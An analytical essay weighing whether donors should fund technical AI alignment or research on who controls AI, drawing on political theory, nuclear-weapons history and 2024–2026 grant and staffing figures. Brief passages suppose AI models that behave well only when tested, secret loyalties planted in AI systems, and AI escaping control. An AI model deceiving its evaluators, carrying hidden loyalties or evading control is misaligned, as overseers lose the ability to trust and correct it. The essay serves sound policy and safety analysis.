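Societies have long experience restraining ambitious people. Constitutions divide power, courts hear complaints, opposition parties look for scandals and reporters publish them. An ambitious person's rivals also have selfish reasons to resist. 80,000 Hours grants that these defences, together with regulators' ordinary responses, might be enough to stop people from using AI to seize power.

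Misaligned AI doesn't face the range of institutions that oppose human tyrants. Judges can recognize a bribed minister, but they aren't trained to spot a model that behaves well only when tested. Soares told Bateman that some elected officials in the United States were already frightened of superintelligence but felt unable to say so in public. If existing institutions will do much of the work of stopping tyrants without a donor's money, that money might add more to efforts to prevent misalignment, which nobody else is guarding against.

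80,000 Hours replies that the present checks on power suit a world that runs on human labour and in which no group is vastly more capable than the rest. These checks also depend on people being able to tell what is happening. Automation weakens the means to resist more than the incentive. A supreme court may be determined to stop a president, for example, but it needs officials to carry out its orders, and he may have replaced them with software.

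The comparison also leaves out the AI companies, which are powerful and have their own interest in alignment. As Critch pointed out in 2020, they need products that keep working in unfamiliar conditions. They also have a commercial reason to keep their systems within bounds, since few customers would want one that attacks strangers. No company has a similar commercial reason to make its chief executive easier to remove. Market pressure may not produce the kind of alignment that would hold in a superintelligence, and Soares would say it certainly won't. But it does mean that both problems already have some people trying to solve them, and a donor has to ask what each group will leave undone.

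### The danger of publicity

A detailed explanation of how a small group could use AI to take over a state also serves as instructions for doing it. 80,000 Hours takes this objection seriously and calls the subject "a bit of a minefield". Hadshar warned that publicity could inspire power-seekers or set off a scramble. It might also lead those who stand to gain from concentrated power to oppose safeguards.

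80,000 Hours thinks that transparency measures and alignment audits are harder for a power-seeker to exploit than detailed accounts of how a takeover would proceed. It also suggests less inflammatory language, such as "power concentration" instead of "power grabs", and advises people to work on something else if they have neither good judgement on such matters nor access to someone who does. Softer language might make officials less likely to feel accused, though it won't mislead someone determined to seize power.

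Some dangerous uses of AI are obvious without any published research, such as a president commanding an army that always obeys him. Secret loyalties are less obvious, and publishing a detailed method for planting one in an AI system without detection could do real harm. Researchers might keep such methods private and publish tests for detecting secret loyalties, although attackers can also learn something from a good test about what to avoid.

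Alignment research carries a similar danger. Nielsen argues that much of it, though well intended, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. Warnings about misaligned AI have also not always discouraged people from building AI. Bateman observes that Elon Musk, once one of the leading people warning that AI could wipe out humanity, now has his own AI company. The objection about publicity is therefore a reason to choose projects carefully in both fields, and it does not clearly favour alignment.

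### Total importance and the next dollar

Even if all four arguments succeed to some extent and misaligned AI is the more important problem overall, a donor could still do more good by giving the next dollar to research on who controls AI.

Davidson's ranking of coups rests on the same reasoning. Suppose, using invented figures, that alignment is ten times as important as who controls AI, that alignment research receives $200 million a year and research on who controls AI receives $5 million, and that doubling either budget would solve the same share of its problem. The next dollar would then do four times as much good in research on who controls AI.

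That advantage would shrink as the smaller budget grew, because each further doubling would cost more. At $20 million, a dollar would do equal good in either field, and beyond that point the best split of new money would be ten dollars to alignment for every dollar to research on who controls AI. Someone could therefore favor raising the smaller budget from $5 million to $20 million and still agree that alignment deserves ten times as much money in total. But if each doubling of the smaller budget achieved less than a quarter of what is assumed here, the next dollar should go to alignment.

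A defender of alignment might object that the two problems are not separate, because good controllers are useless without a system that obeys. In a simple model, a good future requires both that developers make AI obey and that effective checks bind the people it obeys. If the two are independent, the chance of a good future is the first probability multiplied by the second, so the value of raising either one depends on how high the other is.

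The table assumes a 50 per cent chance of effective checks. The 10 per cent row is roughly what MIRI's estimate implies if governments do little. The 75 per cent row uses a figure that Soares attributes to more hopeful researchers. He compares their willingness to accept such odds to keeping a bridge open when it has a one in four chance of collapse.

| Chance that developers make AI obey | Gain in the chance of a good future from one more percentage point on obedience | Gain from one more percentage point on checks |
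|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| 75% | 0.5 points | 0.75 points |

Pessimism about alignment therefore favours alignment research: in the table's first row, an extra percentage point on obedience is worth five times as much as one on checks. But the table leaves out what each point costs. If a point on obedience cost more than five times as much as a point on checks, even a pessimist should fund checks. Soares thinks the field is nowhere near a solution, which suggests that points on obedience are expensive. The model also treats obedience as all or nothing, which understates the value of checks if a half-obedient system could be used to carry out a coup.

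Estimates of the first probability vary widely. Karnofsky cites an informal survey sent to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. Some respondents gave less than a 5 per cent chance that alignment problems would drastically worsen the future, others gave more than 95 per cent, and the rest fell in between. He considers the difficulty of alignment the main open question in choosing between caution and competition, and he gives serious weight to both.

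The people who most fear misaligned AI do not conclude that all new money should go to technical alignment. Karnofsky lists alignment research among clearly valuable activities, alongside research on strategic questions and work towards more thoughtful and inclusive governments. He warned in 2021 that there was "no easy translation" between money and better odds. Soares wants governments to agree to halt the race towards superintelligence and to monitor advanced chips. That is a proposal for AI governance, and it immediately raises questions about who controls AI. Bateman asked him whether a freeze would leave the United States ahead, China a little behind and everyone else at the bottom. Soares answered that other countries could still develop chatbots, self-driving cars and medical tools, and that the United States could offer them remote use of its chips. Those countries would then depend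 on the United States to keep the offer open.

The essay *Alignment to evil* argues that governments would probably organise any shutdown and set the terms on which it ended. It warns that they might use the time to create a project capable of solving alignment, which authoritarians might then capture. MIRI's proposal for an "off-switch" would confine advanced AI work to a limited number of monitored sites and prepare a chain of command for shutting it down. Somebody would have to decide who heads that chain, and who could remove them if they refused to give the order or used the sites for their own ends.

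## What political theory asks of those who hold power

Anyone who could order every advanced AI project in the world to stop would hold enormous power, even if they used it only to keep people safe. Political philosophers have argued for centuries about what could entitle a person to such power, and some now say that alignment researchers can't put the question off until the engineering is finished, because alignment presupposes legitimate authority.

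### Why alignment involves a decision about authority

LaCroix starts from the economic idea of a principal who delegates a task to an agent, as a patient delegates an operation to a surgeon. The agent may pursue something the principal didn't want, or know things the principal cannot check. LaCroix applies both problems to AI and adds that an AI system usually has many principals, who want different things.

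His example is predictive policing. A city wants less crime and buys a system to direct its officers. Nobody can observe future crime, so the developers train the system on past arrests, which reflect where the police have been working as well as where crimes took place. The system sends officers back to the same districts, where they make more arrests, which become the next round of training data. An engineer would call arrests a badly chosen measure, but the residents also had no part in choosing it, cannot inspect the system and have little means of correcting it. The police and the developers, meanwhile, may be satisfied with how it performs.

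Appealing to "the values of humanity" doesn't settle whose aims should count. LaCroix points out that the larger the group that has to agree, the fewer preferences its members share, until only words such as "justice" and "welfare" remain, and those are too vague to train a system on. One reply is that people who disagree about values might still agree on a fair procedure for choosing them. LaCroix accepts that this would help with disputes among principals, but says it would not fix a bad measure or make an opaque model transparent.

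That answer weakens LaCroix's claim that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance. If a perfectly fair assembly could still end up with a system that pursues the wrong thing, some of the work belongs to engineers no matter who is in charge. LaCroix himself says his analysis complements technical research. His more modest claim, that nobody can call a system aligned without saying for whom and by what standard, still holds.

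The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, made a similar complaint in the journal *Science*. Their article, *AI Safety on Whose Terms?* (2023), called the prevailing technical agenda inadequate. Britain had just put £100 million into a taskforce on advanced models, and AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting the teams that dealt with harm from their existing products. According to *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach*, a reading list from the American research institute Data & Society, Lazar and Nelson found that the agenda lacked answers about the accountability society needs from AI companies. Their argument supports more work on such questions, but it doesn't show that technical research has too much money, since an agenda can be both incomplete and underfunded.

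In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) argues that any use of power raises three questions: what it is for, how it is exercised and who exercises it. Good aims answer only the first question. A developer that trains a chatbot to refuse certain requests may well be aligning the model with human values, but it is also making and enforcing rules for millions of users.

Legitimate authority over an AI system can sometimes be established after the system is built, although people who hold this third view often say it cannot. If a company trains a system to put its executives' orders first, and a parliament later requires the system to obey someone else, the company can retrain it. But this won't happen if the executives are by then powerful enough to ignore parliament. How long legitimate authority can be delayed therefore depends on how much power the controllers gain in the meantime.

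### What could give a controller the right

John Locke argued in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free, so nobody may govern them without their consent. Since few people expressly consent, he added that anyone who owns land in a country, or even travels on its roads, tacitly accepts its laws. David Hume replied in 1748 that a man carried onto a ship in his sleep does not consent to the captain's rule merely by staying aboard when his only way off is to jump into the sea.

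Hume's reply applies to AI companies too. Although customers agree to something when they accept a chatbot's terms of service, a tenant whose landlord uses the same model to screen applicants has not, and may not be able to find a landlord who doesn't use it.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, describes a collective counterpart to individual consent, in which a community authorises some of its members to govern. Like consent, this authorisation works only if it is public, people know what they are authorising, and they can withdraw it. He imagines a town that uses a computer to pick 100 litter constables in secret and keeps no record of the choice. The next day a stranger, who may be a real constable, orders you to pick up some litter. Neither you nor any bystander can find out whether she is one, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to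 give her any authority. By the same reasoning, a secret agreement between an AI developer and a defence ministry about whose orders a system obeys could not give anyone the right to issue those orders.

A second tradition is based on fair procedure. John Rawls held that power is legitimate when its holders follow a constitution whose essentials all reasonable citizens could endorse, even if many of them dislike a particular law. Lazar lists more concrete procedural standards, including a limited remit, rules that people know in advance, equal treatment of similar cases, and a chance to see the evidence behind a decision and respond to it.

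Companies can adopt much of this voluntarily. Meta has an Oversight Board, a court-like body that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post and publishes its reasons. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, thinks such a body can help justify how Meta moderates speech, but not why Meta's executives should have that power. Abiri uses "legitimacy" in the sociological sense, to mean a widespread belief among the governed that their rulers have the right to rule. Measuring that belief helps predict whether people will resist, but it is a poor test of whether they should, because rulers can win it by deceiving them.

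Joseph Raz argued that someone has authority over you if you do better at what you already have reason to do by following their directives than by using your own judgement. For example, a walker in fog has good reason to obey a mountain guide. A company whose AI gave consistently excellent advice might claim authority on the same ground, without holding a vote. But according to Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Raz's argument covers only cases where people can still assess the authority's record themselves. Rost also cites the philosopher David Estlund, who uses the term "expert/boss fallacy" for the inference that someone has a right to command because they know more.

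These theories can give different answers about the same decision. During the COVID-19 pandemic, phone apps could record who had been near an infected person. Health officials could have used a central database to help trace contacts by hand, though this would have somewhat reduced privacy. Apple and Google, whose software the apps needed, chose a decentralised design that ruled out such a database. Someone who judges authority by results would ask whether the design saved lives and protected privacy. Lazar says that even if the two companies weighed the values correctly, they had no right to make a choice that belonged to the public health authorities of democratic countries.

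Lazar argues that the standards become stricter as the stakes rise, and stricter again when the power holder makes and enforces rules for others. This is his reply to the objection that every business affects people who never authorised it, yet a baker needs no mandate. His example at the other extreme is unrequited love, where the person who is loved has power over the person who loves them, but whom they love in return is entirely their own affair. A frontier developer is closer to a government than to a baker when public offices depend on its system, but not when it sells a tool for editing photographs. Lazar does not say exactly where the stricter standards begin, so a legislator would have to decide.

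### Answering to somebody

A controller who is entitled to the position may still make terrible decisions. Bovens calls the body that holds someone to account a forum, which can be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a journalist. For the controller to be accountable, the forum must have information about the controller's conduct and be able to debate it with the controller, and the controller must be someone who may face consequences. The forum need not be the controller's employer or superior, and Bovens allows informal consequences, such as a ruined reputation.

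Larkfield, an invented company, has an AI system that advises most of a country's hospitals on what to buy. Its founder is chief executive and holds 60 per cent of the votes. She tells her engineers to make the system favour suppliers in which Larkfield has invested.

The board hears about it within a week. Directors read her instructions, question her for an afternoon and conclude that she has behaved badly. But she has the votes to replace them at the next shareholders' meeting, so the board can get information and debate her conduct but cannot impose consequences.

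Larkfield's regulator can summon the founder and fine the company a tenth of its revenue, but it lacks information. It knows only what Larkfield reports, because the law treats the model as a trade secret and bars inspectors from examining it. The founder answers all their questions truthfully, but nobody asks about hospital purchasing because nobody outside the company has reason to suspect anything.

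Then an engineer leaks the instructions to a newspaper. The public now has the information, and the founder faces consequences because several hospitals cancel their contracts. But she posts a short statement and refuses interviews. In an earlier chapter, Bovens (2005) accepted that the general public could be a "virtual" forum for public managers. Although the public can condemn the founder, no citizen can make her explain herself, so this relation lacks debate.

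Two forums that are weak on their own can sometimes hold someone to account together. Bovens notes that ombudsmen and audit offices often expose waste but cannot punish anyone, so they leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister. If the law required Larkfield's board to send its minutes to the regulator, the regulator would get the information it lacked and could use its existing power to impose fines. That would be a much smaller reform than creating a new agency.

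Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, uses Bovens's three conditions to rate real arrangements. The strongest accountability he describes is in American regulation of medical devices that use AI. Manufacturers submit evidence before a device goes on sale, expert committees discuss evidence in public, and the Food and Drug Administration can order recalls. Software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend does much worse. Trade secrets hide how it works, and no formal body can demand an explanation from the developer when it makes a mistake. Rost says that these are one analyst's ratings, and the medical devices are mostly narrow systems that reviewers can still assess. Still, the ratings suggest that accountability for AI is possible where a legislature has built a forum for it.

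The legal scholar Scott Veitch doubts that any such forum can keep up. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch 2025) argues that autonomous systems are becoming a form of power that legal rules cannot reach, because an algorithm is not a legal person and doesn't fear punishment. That is true of the system, but Larkfield and its founder are legal persons and do fear punishment. Courts have long held owners responsible for animals and machines that cannot understand the law. Veitch's warning has more force if governments come to depend on these systems so heavily that they cannot risk punishing the owner.

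Accountability in Bovens's sense comes after the fact. Some developers have asked the public beforehand how an AI system should behave, but this is consultation, which Bovens counts separately because nobody has to justify anything or face a judgement. Judging only past conduct is also of little use when a decision can't be reversed.

### Removing bad rulers

In *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), Karl Popper argued that political philosophers since Plato had been wrong to start by asking "Who should rule?" Answers such as "the wise" or "the people" seem to leave little reason to restrain whoever fits the description. He proposed asking instead how to organise institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do too much damage. Arguments about which AI company has the most responsible leadership are a modern version of Plato's question. Popper would have asked what happens when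 the responsible leader retires or proves less responsible than expected.

In *Minimalist Conception of Democracy*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski explains why being able to change rulers might be enough to keep the peace. He defends a definition of democracy as just a system that selects rulers by competitive elections. To show how little this requires, he replaces the election with a coin toss. The winners govern and take more than half of whatever there is to share, the losers get the rest, and both sides toss again at the end of the term. Voters can't reward or punish anyone, so rulers have no electoral reason to behave well, but both sides may still prefer the coin toss to fighting.

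Let *x* be the winners' share and *e* the chance that they win the next toss. Each side compares what it expects from continuing to toss the coin (*D*) with what it expects from violence (*R*):

*D*(winners) = *x* + the value of later rounds

*D*(losers) = (1 − *x*) + the value of later rounds

Peace holds while *D* is greater than *R* for both sides. The value of later rounds depends on *x* and *e*, so losers with no real chance of winning later have little reason to wait.

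In an invented example, the total at stake each term is 1, the winners take 60 per cent of it, the coin is fair, and each side values a term at nine-tenths of the one before it. Later rounds are then worth 4.5 to either side, so the winners expect 5.1 in total and the losers 4.9. Permanent possession of everything would be worth 10. If each side has an even chance of winning a war, and a war reduces each side's payoff by 2, fighting is worth 3, so both sides do better to keep tossing the coin.

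Przeworski argues that a contract dividing everything according to each side's strength could not replace the coin toss, because no contract can cover every situation. Someone must decide the cases it leaves open, and if that is always the same person, they can use those decisions to weaken their rivals until the contract has no force. This is a good reason to distrust an AI developer's charter that promises to benefit everyone but lets the founder interpret it permanently.

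Elections also need favourable conditions, since a procedure for removing rulers protects people only if it sometimes removes one. Przeworski reports that democracies are more likely to fall when one party holds more than two-thirds of the legislature, and that presidential democracies can be expected to last 21 years, compared with 72 for parliamentary ones. He suspects this is because presidents seldom lose. Of those who are allowed to run again and do so, two out of three win.

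### Power that nobody has abused

Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that people in an owner's power are unfree even if the owner treats everyone well for decades. His example is the slave of a kindly master. The master never interferes, but he could whenever he liked, and the slave has to stay on good terms with him. Pettit calls the alternative non-domination, which means that nobody has an unchecked ability to interfere in your life.

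A reporter who does all her research with one company's AI system is in a milder version of this position. The company has never threatened her, but it could cut off her account without giving a reason, and she has no comparable system to switch to. She notices that she has become gentler when she writes about the company's chairman. On Pettit's view she has lost some freedom, though a simpler view that counts only actual interference would find no loss. A kinder chairman wouldn't restore that freedom, because she would still need a right of appeal or a rival supplier.

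Lazar rejects Pettit's standard because he thinks nobody can remove every possibility of interference, and that it would be undesirable to try. A large enough group of your neighbours could always gang up on you, for instance. He would rather reduce the risk of wrongful interference, and treats equality and self-government as separate values. A company could answer Lazar, but not Pettit, by saying that its leaders are decent and the risk is low. But nobody can estimate that risk with much confidence, so someone who accepts Lazar's view would still want most of the checks that Pettit recommends.

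### Civilian control of nuclear weapons

Governments have faced a technology of this importance before. In 1945 the US Army ran the American atomic bomb programme. The Atomic Energy Act, which President Truman signed on 1 August 1946, moved the programme to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The president chose its five commissioners with the Senate's approval, a joint committee of Congress supervised them, and the government owned the fissile material and the plants that made it. In 1948 Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of the bombs.

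After Hiroshima, Congress designed a new arrangement for controlling the US atomic programme, and the army gave the programme up. This counts against the claim that legitimate authority cannot be added afterwards. But the army was already under the president's command and depended on Congress for its budget, so Congress was reassigning power that the state already held.

Civilian control also fell well short of democratic control. The same Act kept most information about the weapons secret. In the autumn of 1949 the commission's scientific advisers unanimously opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, and three of the five commissioners agreed with them. Other scientists and officials strongly favoured it, and Truman approved the work in January 1950, after a debate that most of Congress and nearly all of the public had no part in.

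In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985), the political scientist Robert Dahl asked whether democracy could survive decisions like those about the bomb. Citizens of a democracy routinely delegate power, and Dahl did not object as long as they could take it back. He feared that Americans had given up control over nuclear strategy without deciding to, and no longer knew how to recover it.

In *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014), Elaine Scarry argues that an ordinary war needs consent twice, first from the legislators who declare it and then from the many soldiers who fight it. Each soldier's ability to refuse is a check on the government. Nuclear weapons remove both checks, because a president can order the deaths of millions without a vote and needs only a handful of people to carry out the order. Scarry concludes that such weapons are incompatible with constitutional government and that countries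 must dismantle them.

She explains how a weapon can undermine a constitution without anyone amending it, but "monarchy" overstates the result. American presidents have had this power for decades, and they still lose elections and leave office. A nuclear weapon can't collect taxes, run a ministry or arrest an opposition leader, so a president who tried to stay in office illegally would still need the cooperation of thousands of people. Even a launch order has to go through other people. By his own later account, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger told commanders in the last days of Richard Nixon's presidency to check with him before acting on any unusual order from the White House. His authority to give this instruction was doubtful, but he could give it because the orders went to human commanders.

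In that respect AI could be worse than the bomb, since AI systems might do the work of officials and police as well as soldiers. The bomb also differs from privately built AI in other ways. Governments built the bomb with public money, whereas companies with private investors build most frontier AI, so a president can't redirect the work by giving a general a new order. A legislature would have to regulate or buy out the owners, who can fight back in court and threaten to move abroad. The bomb had almost no commercial use, so the government could lock it away with little loss to anyone. Millions of people use AI at work every day, which gives voters a reason to oppose tight control. A trained model is also a file that someone can copy, while a warhead needs rare material from large plants that inspectors can find, although the chips that run the models are more like uranium in this respect.

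The nuclear case is therefore most useful as evidence about institutions. Civilian ownership, a supervising committee and an elected commander were real achievements, but the United States still ended up with one person who could start a nuclear war alone.

### Whether voters know enough

The most common argument for leaving such decisions to experts is that ordinary people do not understand the technology. Few voters could explain how an AI model works, and an emergency involving one might be over before a parliament could meet. Writing about politics in general, the philosopher Jason Brennan has argued that voters are incompetent enough to justify restricting who takes part.

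Dahl called rule by experts "guardianship" and traced it to Plato. He thought guardians would need more than technical knowledge to justify their rule. They would also need to understand which ends are worth pursuing, and have the virtue to pursue them against their own interests. Training in physics provides neither. A strategist may know how many people a nuclear exchange would kill, but no science determines how much risk of one a country should accept to deter an invasion. Specialists also tend to know one part of a problem very well and the rest no better than anyone else.

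The dispute over the hydrogen bomb supports him. Scientists disagreed about whether the bomb would work and about whether any country should own a weapon that could kill civilians on that scale. A physicist had no more authority than a schoolteacher on the second question. Many decisions about AI also combine technical and moral questions. Engineers can estimate how often a system will fail, but everyone who would suffer from the failures has a claim to help decide what failure rate is acceptable.

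Dahl acknowledged that this doesn't make voters competent. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), he proposed that about a thousand citizens, chosen by lot, study a difficult issue for perhaps a year and then announce their conclusions. He also didn't want the public to carry out policy itself. His argument allows a legislature to appoint experts, give them a limited task and dismiss them if they abuse their authority.

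Delegation also addresses much of the worry about speed. A town gives its fire brigade powers in advance and reviews their use afterwards, rather than voting on how to fight each fire. An official could likewise have authority to shut down a dangerous AI system at once, under rules that a parliament has already debated, and have to justify the decision within a week. Delegation works less well when the emergency action can't be undone, because an inquiry would come too late to reverse an unnecessary nuclear launch or an order that let an AI system escape control.

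A harder version of the objection concerns knowledge that even experts lack. Rost argues that theories of legitimate government all assume rulers and ruled can roughly follow one another's thinking. Citizens can't endorse reasons they don't understand, or notice an arbitrary decision if they can't tell what a reasonable one looks like. Under a superintelligent ruler, he says, they could do neither. His argument is about machines that rule rather than people who control them, and a chief executive is no harder to understand than a minister. But the same problem arises if the executive defends a decision by saying that her AI recommended it for reasons nobody can follow.

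Lazar sets a more achievable standard, requiring only that a reasonably competent citizen be able to find out whether the right people made a decision in the right way. A citizen doesn't need to understand a neural network to learn who approved a change to it, what the rules allowed and whether anyone could have said no. Larkfield's founder would not meet this standard.

### When rulers no longer need people

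These theories all set out what controllers owe to others, but they explain much less well why a controller would comply. Locke's subjects could stop obeying a tyrant, and he thought they had a right to. Bovens's forum can order a fine, but somebody has to collect it. In the past, enforcement has usually depended on enough officials, workers and soldiers siding with the law.

Przeworski comes closest to explaining compliance, and his explanation depends on how many people each side has. He describes voting as "flexing muscles". If all adults are about equally able to fight, an election result forecasts who would win a civil war, so the losing side can accept defeat without fighting one. He admits that the forecast becomes unreliable once fighting is professional and technical, since a minority with better weapons might then win.

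Automation would change the invented figures for the coin toss. Suppose the side in office had an obedient machine army, so that it would win a war 95 times out of 100 and lose only 0.5 in the fighting. War would then be worth 9 to that side, compared with 5.1 for tossing again. Its opponents would still lose 2 in the fighting, so they would do worse by going to war than by giving in and getting nothing. The people in office would no longer have a selfish reason to respect the constitution, even though it hadn't changed.

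Past experience is more encouraging than the model. Rich countries have had professional armies for generations, and when Przeworski wrote in the 1990s, no democracy had ever fallen in a country with an income per person above that of Argentina in 1976. Generals could have overruled voters in many of these countries and did not. He argues that rulers still learn from elections who would resist them and over what, and habit and conviction probably matter as well. But professional soldiers are citizens who have to be willing to fire on other citizens, so this record is weak evidence of what would happen with an army that has no such scruples.

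One possible remedy is to design military AI systems to obey whoever lawfully won the last election, so that an incumbent who lost would also lose control of the army. That would require technical alignment good enough to survive tampering by the most powerful person in the country. Someone would also have to enter the winner's name into the systems, and a president who appointed that official could make sure the wrong name was entered.

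## How money and researchers are divided

Deciding who should enter the winner's name, and how a court could correct a false entry, would take lawyers and political scientists as well as engineers. Charities have begun to fund this kind of research, but the sums they have announced are tiny compared with what they give to AI safety as a whole. Nobody tracks the two separately, so any comparison has to rely on grant lists, funders' letters and rough staff counts.

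### What charities spend

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest charitable funder of AI safety. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding (training people and setting up organisations) in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

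A rough mid-2026 tally of the main funders, based largely on their public grants, puts Coefficient Giving's 2025 total higher, at about $400 million, and the other funders' combined total at about $150 million. For 2026, it includes about $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, a charity that owns a large stake in OpenAI and gave nothing to this field in 2025. It also includes about $350 million from Longview Philanthropy, which advises wealthy donors.

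Both of those 2026 figures are guesses. The first is based on $130 million in grants the OpenAI Foundation had already announced and its plan to give $1 billion to all causes during the year. The second is double what Longview moved between January and June. Some money may also be counted twice, because large funders give to smaller ones that make their own grants. Most importantly for the question of neglect, the tally does not separate technical alignment from governance.

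Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, has published part of that split. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Alexander Berger, 2026) reports that the technical AI safety team gave $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. If the letter and the later post count the same grants, technical work rose from 27 per cent of the AI total to 45 per cent. The other $194 million in 2025 also had to cover security and fieldbuilding, so not all of it went to governance.

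Berger explains the increase by saying that in early 2025 his staff saw that better AI systems were making safety experiments easier, and that researchers mainly lacked money and colleagues. They published a detailed list of projects they wanted to fund, and researchers applied. His explanation doesn't involve a choice between alignment and research on who controls AI. Far fewer people might have been ready to apply if a team had published a similar list on the removal of AI executives.

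Individual grants are hard to sort into technical alignment and research on who controls AI. In September 2025 Coefficient Giving recommended $28.7 million over three years for the research group FAR.AI. According to the grant text reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI*, that single sum covers a larger technical team, an internship and fellowship programme, and a governance team. The $11.5 million over two years listed in Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy* is clearly for governance, but the institute works on standards, chips and international agreements, and only some of this concerns who holds power over AI. *Request for Proposals*, Coefficient Giving's call for governance projects with a deadline in January 2026, also combines law and policy with technical governance. It offers most projects between $200,000 and $2 million a year.

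Technical grants can now be much larger than that. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. That is more than the funder's technical team gave in all of 2025. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy AI systems under control, is to receive more than $70 million over two years. An institute that will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety got an initial $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation.

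The funding gap used to be smaller. In one compilation of known grants, governance received $0.4 million in 2018 and $18.4 million in 2023, when technical safety received $24.6 million. A few large grants can distort such a series, though. In 2019 Coefficient Giving promised $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which is more than the compilation's total for governance from 2020 to 2023. The field was also much smaller then, so these figures are weak evidence of how money is divided now.

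### Companies and governments

Charities pay for only part of alignment research. Frontier developers also employ alignment staff, but they don't publish budgets that an outsider could add to the charities' figures. Their promises are a poor substitute for those budgets. In July 2023 OpenAI said it would devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to a new alignment team over four years, but it disbanded the team in May 2024.

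Investors have also put roughly $268 million into start-ups that work on AI safety. A start-up that tests models can sell its tests to AI companies, but a scholar who studies how to dismiss the head of such a company has nothing to sell them.

Governments entered the field later. In July 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund for outside researchers that started with £15 million, with backers including Anthropic and Amazon Web Services. The compilation of known grants attributes about $159 million to the institute and $74 million to ARIA, a British agency for speculative research. It suggests that government money for AI safety overtook charitable money around 2023, though Coefficient Giving's recent growth may have reversed that. Much of the government money pays for testing whether models could help someone build a weapon or break into a computer, which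 is safety work but not alignment in the narrow sense.

Grant records can miss most of the work in a field. The same compilation lists only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, but a keyword search of preprints returns 34 papers on the subject from 2020 and 657 from 2025. Companies and universities must have paid for most of that work through salaries. Law professors who write about executive power are also paid salaries, so a list of grants would miss them too.

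### Counting people

By a rough count from 2025, about 600 full-time-equivalent workers were in technical AI safety and about 500 in non-technical safety work. Comparable estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. Non-technical work grew much faster, so it is hard to argue that AI governance in general has been neglected compared with technical safety.

The 2025 figures cover organisations found through web searches and an AI research tool, with the number of safety staff estimated after visiting each organisation's website. Readers soon reported both undercounts and overcounts. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley, listed with 10 technical staff, thought 18 was closer. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, listed with 25 people, guessed that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the most advanced AI. The numbers for companies,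 such as 40 at Anthropic and 15 at OpenAI, also look low, and the list mostly omits academics who study safety outside specialist organisations.

Only some of the 500 non-technical staff study who controls AI. The largest group, 50 people, works at the European AI Office, which helps enforce the European Union's AI law. The office is therefore a check on those who control AI, but its staff are mainly officials rather than researchers. The 500 also include campaigners and forecasters. The listed organisations whose work most clearly concerns those who control AI are very small. Five people support whistleblowers at the AI Whistleblower Initiative, one person runs the watchdog AI Lab Watch, and eight work at Forethought, where AI-enabled coups are only one of the subjects studied.

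80,000 Hours counted a few dozen people working on AI-driven power concentration at a handful of organisations, and even fewer worked on it full-time. If "a few dozen" means 30 to 60, the 600 technical safety staff outnumbered them by 10 to 20 to one. The true ratio is probably higher, because the 600 are full-time equivalents and many of the few dozen work on the problem part-time.

### Money meant for the study of controllers

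In September 2025, 80,000 Hours knew of only one public grant round on AI-enabled power concentration, worth $4 million, though it said more money was available privately. The subject and amount match *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, a programme run by the Future of Life Institute, a charity that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The programme invited applications in 2024, offered between $1 million and $4 million in total for projects lasting up to three years, and funded thirteen projects.

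Some recipients directly study those who control AI. The news organisations CalMatters and The Markup are tracking AI companies' lobbying and campaign contributions. The Institute for Security and Technology is working with lawyers on when American agencies should let national security influence an antitrust case against an AI company. Others are doing computer science. The Center for AI Safety will look for researchers to build safeguards that people can't strip out of a downloadable model, and the Canadian institute Mila will simulate social media to test defences against AI-driven manipulation. These technical projects might well keep power dispersed, but they do not examine who holds it or how those holding it could be removed.

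The Future of Life Institute says its first aim was to find out who was working on the problem. It also told applicants that it did not want projects that merely expanded existing remedies for concentrated power. A competition lawyer seeking to continue her ordinary work on monopolies would have been unlikely to get funding, so we can't infer from the size of the round how much work of that sort is going on.

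A second public round, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration*, closed to applications on 2 July 2026. It covered twelve areas, including company policies, oversight of AI in government, mass surveillance and control of autonomous weapons. Longview expected most grants to start at between $100,000 and $2 million a year. It also offered funding, typically for about three months, to individuals who wanted to move into the subject. Its examples included a professor buying time off from teaching and a former soldier retraining to work on oversight of military AI.

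Longview's call does not specify total funding. One typical grant in each of the twelve areas would total between $1.2 million and $24 million a year. The higher figure would be six times the earlier round but less than 2.5 per cent of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. Not all of the money would go to research on who controls AI, because the areas include technical methods for detecting secret loyalties and for making AI systems follow the law.

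In *New RFP on extreme power concentration*, the programme officer who announced the round called the problem possibly "one of the most important and neglected" in the world. Someone inviting applications has an obvious reason to say so, but Longview Philanthropy also described the area as nascent and offered to fund training programmes and conferences, which suggests that the field did not yet have enough researchers.

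### Why $4 million out of $400 million is not 1 per cent

80,000 Hours knew of one public funding round for research on who controls AI, which was $4 million from the Future of Life Institute. That amount equals 1 per cent of Coefficient Giving's estimated $400 million in giving for 2025, but the two sums came from different funders, so 1 per cent is not this research's share of the money.

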